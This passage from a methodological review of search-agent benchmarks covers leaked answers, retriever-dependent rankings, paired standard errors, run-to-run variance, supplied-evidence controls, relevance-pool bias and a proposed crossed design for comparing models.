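| Fictional world | Makes them useless | Blocks them if the agent can search only that world | Invented documents may be simpler than real ones |
| Recent questions | Excludes most of them until newer models learn the facts | Does not block them once the answers are public | Recent facts may be harder to find |
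| Closed-book run | Shows how many questions the model can answer alone | Does not detect them | Misses partial knowledge that helps the model search |
| Fixed corpus | Leaves them in place | Blocks them if the agent has no web access | Cannot show how the agent copes with a changing web |

Sharifymoghaddam and colleagues combined a fixed corpus, which keeps out leaked answers, with a closed-book run, which estimates what the model already knew. A fictional world goes further by making remembered facts useless, but a model trained on a published world, such as the one Kabra and colleagues generated, may learn its facts. Gu and colleagues can replace their world cheaply, since generating both sets of documents and the questions cost about $372.

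Recent questions also become less useful as newer models learn the answers. A model trained in late 2026 may already know the facts behind LiveBrowseComp, so its developers would need to repeat the closed-book test before comparing its score with those from May. Wang, Wang and colleagues plan to repeat the test for EvoBrowseComp every year and remove any question that most of the newest models can answer without tools.

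## How should models be compared across retrieval settings?

Which of two models performs better can depend on the retriever. In the first BrowseComp-Plus results, Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 19.04% with BM25 and Claude Opus 4 scored 15.54%, but with the dense retriever Qwen3-Embedding-8B, Claude Opus 4 led by 36.14% to 28.67%. A fair comparison therefore needs more than one retrieval environment. It also needs enough questions and runs to rule out chance, and some way to separate skill at searching from skill at reading.

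### Did the order really change?

Statisticians speak of an interaction when a change helps one model more than another. With two models and two retrievers, the interaction is the difference between the two gains:

$$I=\underbrace{(36.14-15.54)}_{\text{Opus 4}}-\underbrace{(28.67-19.04)}_{\text{Gemini 2.5 Pro}}=20.60-9.63=10.97$$

$I$ would be zero if the dense retriever had helped both models equally. If the four scores $p_j$ are treated as independent, its standard error is

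$$\text{SE}(I)=\sqrt{\sum_{j=1}^{4}\frac{p_j(1-p_j)}{830}}\approx 2.9\text{ points}$$

The interaction is thus 3.7 standard errors from zero. Ten models form 45 pairs, so picking this pair after seeing the results makes a large difference easier to find. But the probability that chance would produce an interaction this large in any of the 45 pairs is at most about 1%. Opus 4 also gained more as measured by the fall in wrong answers (24% compared with 12%).

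The evidence that the two models changed places is weaker. Opus 4's lead with the dense retriever is 3.3 standard errors, but Gemini's lead with BM25 is only 29 questions, or 1.9 standard errors. The two models may have been about equally good with BM25.

The independence assumption is also wrong, because both models answered the same questions with both retrievers. A question that is hard for one model is usually hard for the other. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) therefore recommends calculating differences question by question. Let $x$ be 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. For question $i$,

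$$d_i=(x_i^{\text{Opus,dense}}-x_i^{\text{Opus,BM25}})-(x_i^{\text{Pro,dense}}-x_i^{\text{Pro,BM25}})$$

The average of the $d_i$ is the same interaction as before, but its standard error is now

$$\text{SE}_{\text{paired}}=\sqrt{\frac{1}{n(n-1)}\sum_{i=1}^{n}(d_i-\bar d)^2}$$

If each pair of the four sets of results had a correlation of 0.5, the standard error of the interaction would fall from 2.9 points to 2.1, and that of Gemini's lead with BM25 would fall from 1.9 to 1.3. The lead would then be 2.7 standard errors, which would be fairly strong evidence of a reversal. Chen and colleagues' published table contains only totals, so readers can't calculate the actual correlations from it. *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation* (2026) extends the paired method to more than two models.

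Gemini 2.5 Pro was unusual among the ten models in falling from fourth place with BM25 to eighth with the dense retriever. GPT-5, o3 and gpt-oss-120B held the top three places with both. The newer models tested with both retrievers also kept their order, with Gemini 3.7 Flash ahead of Kimi K2.5, GPT-5.4-nano and GLM-4.7. Models with similar scores are more likely to switch places, because a small difference in gains is enough to reverse their order. *Rethinking Reasoning-Intensive Retrieval* (2026) found a similar pattern among retrievers. The best ones kept their places, while the order of the weaker ones depended more on how well they suited the agent.

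Other parts of the harness can also change how models rank. *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (2026), a position paper, cites a case on the coding benchmark SWE-bench Pro where adding one search subagent reversed the order of MiniMax 2.5 and Claude Opus 4.6. In *The Harness Is the Model* (2026), four models handled 156 cases governed by banking conduct rules. Qwen3.8-flash-next had the highest compliance rate when a reviewer checked its work (93.6%) and the lowest when it had to search for the policy (82.1%). But a test of whether the harness affected the four models differently gave a p-value of 0.07, so these changes in rank could be due to chance.

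### Small test sets and repeated runs

Many newer comparisons use far fewer than 830 questions. On ClimbMix, GPT-6.1 Sol scored 85.0% on 80 questions from BrowseComp-Plus. The standard error is $\sqrt{0.85\times0.15/80}$, or 4.0 points, which gives a 95% margin of about 8 points. With 830 questions, the margin would be 2.4 points. If two models each answer 80 questions and score about 85%, a gap of less than 11 points could easily be chance, unless the researchers compare the results question by question.

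This makes an earlier reversal look doubtful. In the same harness, Qwen3.8-27B beat Tongyi-DeepResearch-30B on BrowseComp-Plus but lost to it on ClimbMix, where Qwen answered 20 of 57 questions correctly and Tongyi answered 26. That gap is only about 1.2 standard errors.

The 8-point margin also doesn't account for anything that shifts a whole run's results, such as a developer changing the model it serves under the same name. Sharifymoghaddam and colleagues ran each model only once, so they couldn't measure such shifts.

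Repeating the runs helps, but it can't replace a larger set of questions. Let $p_i$ be an agent's chance of answering question $i$ correctly. If the agent answers $n$ questions in each of $m$ independent runs, the variance of its average score is

$$\text{Var}=\frac{V_q}{n}+\frac{V_r}{nm}$$

$V_q$ is the variance of $p_i$ between questions, and $V_r$ is the average of $p_i(1-p_i)$, which measures luck within a question. More runs reduce only the $V_r$ term. If luck accounted for a quarter of the variance in GPT-6.1 Sol's score on the 80 questions, unlimited runs would narrow the margin only from 7.8 points to 6.8. Repeated runs are more useful for comparing two agents on the same questions, because much of the variation between questions then cancels out.

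Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026), in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, measured how much scores vary between repeated runs of the same setup. They ran three coding models in two harnesses at two temperature settings, with ten runs for each combination, on the 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified. The best and worst runs of the same combination differed by 2.2 to 6.0 points. Setting the temperature to zero, which in theory makes a model's output repeatable, did not remove the variation. Two runs often diverged within the first few percent of their text and then tried different solutions. Search agents' runs probably diverge early too, since a slightly different first query can return different documents and change every later query.

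The standard deviation between runs was often about 1.5 points. To have an 80% chance of detecting a true difference of $\delta$ points at the usual 5% level, researchers need about

$$m=\frac{2(1.96+0.84)^2\,\sigma^2}{\delta^2}$$

runs of each agent, where $\sigma$ is the standard deviation between runs. With $\sigma=1.5$, a two-point difference requires nine runs per agent and a one-point difference requires 36.

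How much an agent's score varies between repeated runs differs greatly across search benchmarks. *ModalSearcher* (2026) ran three agents five times each on BrowseComp-VL, a test that includes images, and the standard deviations were between 0.6 and 0.9 points. Grading the same answers five times produced at most a tenth of that variance, so most of the variation came from the agents and their search results, not from the judge. In *AgentSWE* (2026), four evaluations of one unchanged agent on a BrowseComp task had a standard deviation of 10.4. Researchers therefore can't assume that another study's figure applies to their own test. *What Does a Harness Buy?* (2026) argues that anyone who reports an effect of changing the harness should also rerun the old harness unchanged and show that the effect is larger than the difference between reruns.

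### Supplying the evidence

A supplied-evidence test, which gives the model the supporting documents directly, helps to separate failures in searching from failures in reading.

| Model on BrowseComp-Plus | With the dense retriever | With evidence supplied |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 35.4% | 93.5% |
| Qwen3-32B | 10.4% | 83.3% |

The gap between GPT-4.1 and Qwen3-32B shrank from 25 points to 10 when they were given the documents and didn't have to search. Much of the remaining gap arose because the documents for 50 questions were too long for Qwen3-32B's context window. On the other 780, it answered 88.6% correctly. Qwen3-32B's main weakness was therefore in searching, which fits its average of less than one search per question. Human annotators reviewed the 54 questions that GPT-4.1 missed and confirmed that the supplied documents were enough to answer every one.

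But the 58-point difference between GPT-4.1's two scores reflects more than the retriever's failures. The supplied documents were complete and came without distractors, while the search results were cut short. In the lighthouse example, a model given Nora Penhale's biographical note doesn't have to work out which of several Penhales the question is about. Some correct answers in either condition may also come from memory, which only a closed-book run can help estimate.

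Sharifymoghaddam and colleagues instead applied the control to the 34 of 423 ClimbMix questions that GPT-6.1 Sol had missed when it searched. They gave it the relevant documents, with all tools turned off, and it answered 32 correctly. It answered all 12 of the missed questions from BrowseComp-Plus, all four from Total Recall QA, ten of 11 from HotpotQA and six of seven from DeepSearchQA.

This makes it unlikely that the questions were beyond the model's reasoning ability. But it doesn't show that search failed to find the evidence because, as Sharifymoghaddam and colleagues point out, the model may have retrieved a document and then misread it. The model might also have answered some of the 32 questions correctly on a second attempt with search, and rerunning the 34 questions with search would show how many. The result of 32 out of 34 also isn't a supplied-evidence score for the whole benchmark,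 since nobody tested whether the model would still answer the other 389 questions correctly when given the evidence.

A third condition would separate these causes better. Researchers could remove the search tool and give the model the full text of the documents its own searches had returned. If the model answered correctly, the original run had found enough evidence but presented or used it badly. If it succeeded only with the complete set of supporting documents, the search had probably missed some of the evidence.

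### One shared tool or each agent's own?

Researchers disagree about which search tool makes a comparison fair. *LIFESEARCH* (Wang, Jin and colleagues, 2026) tested 12 agents in one harness on 203 research tasks from everyday life and work. GPT-5.6 Sol came first with 63.4%. Because every model had the same tools, a higher score can't come from a better search engine. But a model may score higher because the shared tool happens to resemble the one its developer used in training.

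The coding experiments by Bjarnason and colleagues show how much the choice of a shared harness can affect a comparison between models. They tested DeepSWE-preview and Devstral-2 in R2E-Gym, the harness that DeepSWE's developers had used to train it, and in a minimal harness of their own that no developer could have trained on. Devstral-2 scored 63.5% to DeepSWE's 31.4% in the minimal harness, but only 34.9% to 34.4% in R2E-Gym. Its lead shrank by nearly 32 points, far more than the variation between runs. Familiarity is a possible cause, but it doesn't explain the result by itself, since DeepSWE scored only three points higher in its training harness and most of the change came from Devstral-2 doing much worse there.

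The alternative is to let each agent use the search tool its developer provides. This tests what customers get, but as with any test on the live web, the score reflects both the model and the search engine, and a rerun may return different evidence, as *Similar Accuracy, Unequal Evidence* (2026) warns about its own comparison of commercial search services.

*T-Search* (Tsymboi, Latypov and colleagues, 2026) shows how difficult it is to make a shared environment equal for every agent. Its agent, also called T-Search, finds and ranks evidence but leaves the answer to another model. The paper compares it with six released agents, all searching the same stored documents with Qwen3-Embedding-8B. The table shows five of the six, with recall averaged over three English and four Russian test sets.

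| Agent | Search limit | Separate model reads opened pages | Documents counted | Average recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| T-Search | Five rounds of about 32,000 tokens | No | Up to ten that it selects | 56.0% |
| Harness-1 | 40 steps | No | Up to ten that it selects | 35.7% |
| Tongyi-DeepResearch | 100 model calls or 150 minutes | Yes | Everything its searches return | 52.6% |
| WebSailor-32B | 40 calls | Yes | Everything its searches return | 36.9% |
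| WebDancer-32B | 50 model calls | Yes | Everything its searches return | 33.2% |
| Search-R1-32B | Four searches | No | Everything its searches return | 14.1% |

The agents use the same retriever but differ in most other ways. Tsymboi and colleagues acknowledge that an agent credited for everything its searches return has an advantage over one that must choose ten documents. They also removed some of Tongyi-DeepResearch's tools, including code execution and scholarly search, and turned off a checking tool that Harness-1 normally uses. They warn that their experiments do not reproduce the original developers' test settings. Search-R1's 14.1% is therefore a result for one adapted version with a budget of four searches, and is little evidence of how well the model could search with a larger budget.

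Tsymboi and colleagues also ran several general-purpose models inside T-Search's harness. The best of them, GLM-5.1, averaged 54.0%, two points behind T-Search. This comparison is fairer because the models shared the same limits and scoring, but only T-Search had trained in that harness. Its small lead might disappear in a harness that is new to both models. They say that T-Search's quality can shift in a different loop, and advise users to keep the released harness and test the agent on their own documents.

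Comparing agents with a single shared retriever can still be misleading, because the choice of retriever can make the same agent look strong on one benchmark and weak on another. When Tsymboi and colleagues replaced the dense retriever with BM25, T-Search's recall fell from 65.4% to 39.5% on BrowseComp-Plus but rose from 54.5% to 66.9% on the English version of SynthComp, a set of synthetic questions.

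*DRBench Pro* (Huang, Yan and colleagues, 2026) avoids some of this trouble by reporting results for native and shared search separately. Agents write research reports on 144 topics, and the benchmark measures how many relevant facts each report covers. In one group, each model uses its provider's web search. In another, every model uses the same research workflow, search tools and budget to search a stored copy of English Wikipedia. The third group consists of complete deep-research products.

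Only Qwen3.8 Max appears in both of the first two groups. It scored 36.5% with its native search, the lowest of the six models in that group, and 47.9% in the shared framework. The higher score would have put it third in the native group, just ahead of GPT-5.6 Sol, so its native score understated what it could do in a different set-up. But the 11.4-point difference isn't due to the search engine alone, because the shared framework also organised the research into steps. The framework had another advantage because Huang, Yan and colleagues built both the questions and the scoring criteria from Wikipedia.

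Claude Opus 5 scored highest overall, at 57.0% with native search, but Huang, Yan and colleagues did not test it in the shared framework. Its lead over Qwen3.8 Max is 20.5 points if both use native search, and 9.1 points if Qwen's score comes from the shared framework. Neither figure shows how the two models would compare with the same tools.

How to compare models depends on the purpose of the comparison. A company choosing a search product should test each product with its own tools. A researcher who wants to know how well models search should give them all the same tools, then repeat the test with several other sets. Phukan, Goyal and Pruthi (2026) did both kinds of test with eight models in *BlindToChange*. They used native search to see what users would experience, and a shared search service to hold the search engine constant and record every query. Even the shared test doesn't fully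 isolate a model's ability, because Mu and colleagues showed that the results of such a test depend on both what the interface allows and how well the model has learned to use it.

### Relevance judgments that favour the agents already tested

Incomplete relevance judgments can also bias comparisons of evidence recall. Nobody can read all 553 million documents in ClimbMix, so researchers judge a pool of candidates and treat every other document as irrelevant. The TREC retrieval evaluations have long built their pools from the documents that participating systems return. This favors agents whose searches contributed to the pool, because the unusual documents they found were judged, while an agent tested later gets no credit for relevant documents outside the pool.

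Sharifymoghaddam and colleagues added documents from their three tested agents to an existing pool. Judging these documents produced 3,456 new relevant question-document pairs, about 8% of the total. In 86% of these pairs, only one of the three agents had found the document. Qwen 3.5 9B alone contributed 1,353 pairs, or about three per question. Had the team left Qwen out of the pool, all of these would have counted as irrelevant when it was tested. A fourth agent would probably have hundreds of relevant finds counted as irrelevant in this way, and the team acknowledges that the judgments favour the three agents already tested.

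*Incremental Pooled LLM Evaluation for Cost-Effective Retrieval Model Selection* (2026) measured this effect by removing the documents that only one family of retrievers had contributed and scoring the retrievers again. This reversed the order of ten pairs of retrievers on TREC-COVID, a set of questions about the pandemic, but none on Natural Questions, probably because different retrievers mostly found the same documents there. The bias can hurt the best systems most. *Better Retrievers, Worse Labels* (2026) cites an experiment that checked unjudged documents among the top ten results. Half of those returned by the older reranker monoT5 were relevant, compared with 86% to 88% of those returned by newer rerankers that reason before ranking.

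Researchers can correct this bias by judging the new documents whenever an agent joins the comparison, then recalculating every agent's score. In the incremental-pooling experiments, this corrected all 19 ranking errors that the older method had caused. If judging is too expensive, researchers can at least report how many of each agent's documents are unjudged. Accuracy is less affected by this bias because a grader compares the final answer with a reference answer, regardless of which documents the agent used.

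The model that helped build a benchmark may also have an advantage. Claude Opus 4.8 wrote the questions and scoring criteria for DRBench Pro, where Claude Opus 5 came first. Huang, Yan and colleagues rebuilt ten of the tasks with Kimi K2.6. Opus 5 still came first, but its lead over Grok 4.5 fell from 5.6 points to 2.6. Ten tasks are too few to show how much of the original lead came from the choice of builder.

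### A design for comparing models

A good comparison would test every model in every environment (a crossed design) and change one part of the environment at a time. BrowseComp-Plus is suitable because it has 830 questions, relevance judgments and a corpus that anyone can index. Each environment could pair one of two retrievers (BM25 with well-chosen parameters or a strong dense retriever) with one of two interfaces (one that shows only excerpts or one that also lets the model open documents). Three runs in each of the four environments would make 12 runs per model.

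| Condition | What the model receives | What it helps to measure |
|---|---|---|
| Shared search | Each of the four environments in turn | How well the model searches, and how much that depends on the environment |
| Closed-book | The question only | How many questions the model can answer from memory or by guessing |
| Supplied evidence | All the supporting documents | How well the model reads and combines evidence |
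| Own results | The documents its own searches returned, in full | Whether a failed search had already found enough |
| Native search | The developer's own search tool | How well the product works for its users |

The native results belong in a separate table, because they measure a different thing.

*MedicalHarness* (2026) offers a way to analyse such a design. Adapted to retrieval environments, it writes the score of model $m$ in environment $e$ on run $s$ as

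$$y_{mes}=\mu+\alpha_m+\beta_e+\gamma_{me}+\varepsilon_{mes}$$

Here $\mu$ is the average of all the scores, $\alpha_m$ is how far the model's average lies above or below it, and $\beta_e$ is the same for the environment. The interaction $\gamma_{me}$ is the part of the score that depends on the combination of model and environment, and $\varepsilon_{mes}$ is the variation between runs. Squaring and adding up each kind of term shows how much of the total variation it accounts for.

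For the four scores of Gemini 2.5 Pro and Opus 4, the retriever accounts for 87% of the variation, the interaction between model and retriever for 11.5%, and the model for 1.5%. Averaged over both retrievers, Opus 4 leads by two points. A ranking based on these averages would hide that its lead came entirely from one retriever. Chen and colleagues ran each combination once, so the 11.5% also includes any variation between runs. The three runs in the proposed design would separate this out.

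With 830 questions and a correlation of 0.5 between results, one run per combination has an 80% chance of detecting an interaction of about six points. With 80 questions, the interaction would have to be about 19 points for the same chance of detection. Researchers who can't afford the full design should therefore cut the number of environments or models before the number of questions. Li and colleagues paid between $1,016 and $1,440 to run Claude Sonnet 4.6 once over all 830 questions, so 12 runs of a similarly priced model would cost roughly $12,000 to $17,000.

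All models should have the same maximum budget and be free to stop early. The budget should be set in tokens or money as well as tool calls, since some agents send several queries in one call. The results should include accuracy at several budget levels and the share of runs that reached the limit. Reasoning effort matters just as much, because a comparison at a single effort level can place the same model near the bottom or at the top. Phukan and colleagues asked models for recommendations in which an obvious candidate had recently died. At low effort, GPT-5.4 ran no search on 58.5% of these requests and trailed the open models by 34 to 52.5 points. At high effort, it searched on 97.5% of them and did better than every other model.

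Developers should also disclose which corpus, retriever and interface they used to train each model to search, so that readers can see which environments were familiar to it. If a developer won't disclose these details, the results should list them as unknown. An unexpectedly high score with one retriever could then mean either that the model adapts well or that it trained with that retriever. At least one environment should be new to all the models. Researchers can ensure this by writing their own interface, as Bjarnason and colleagues did, and keeping it private until the tests are finished.
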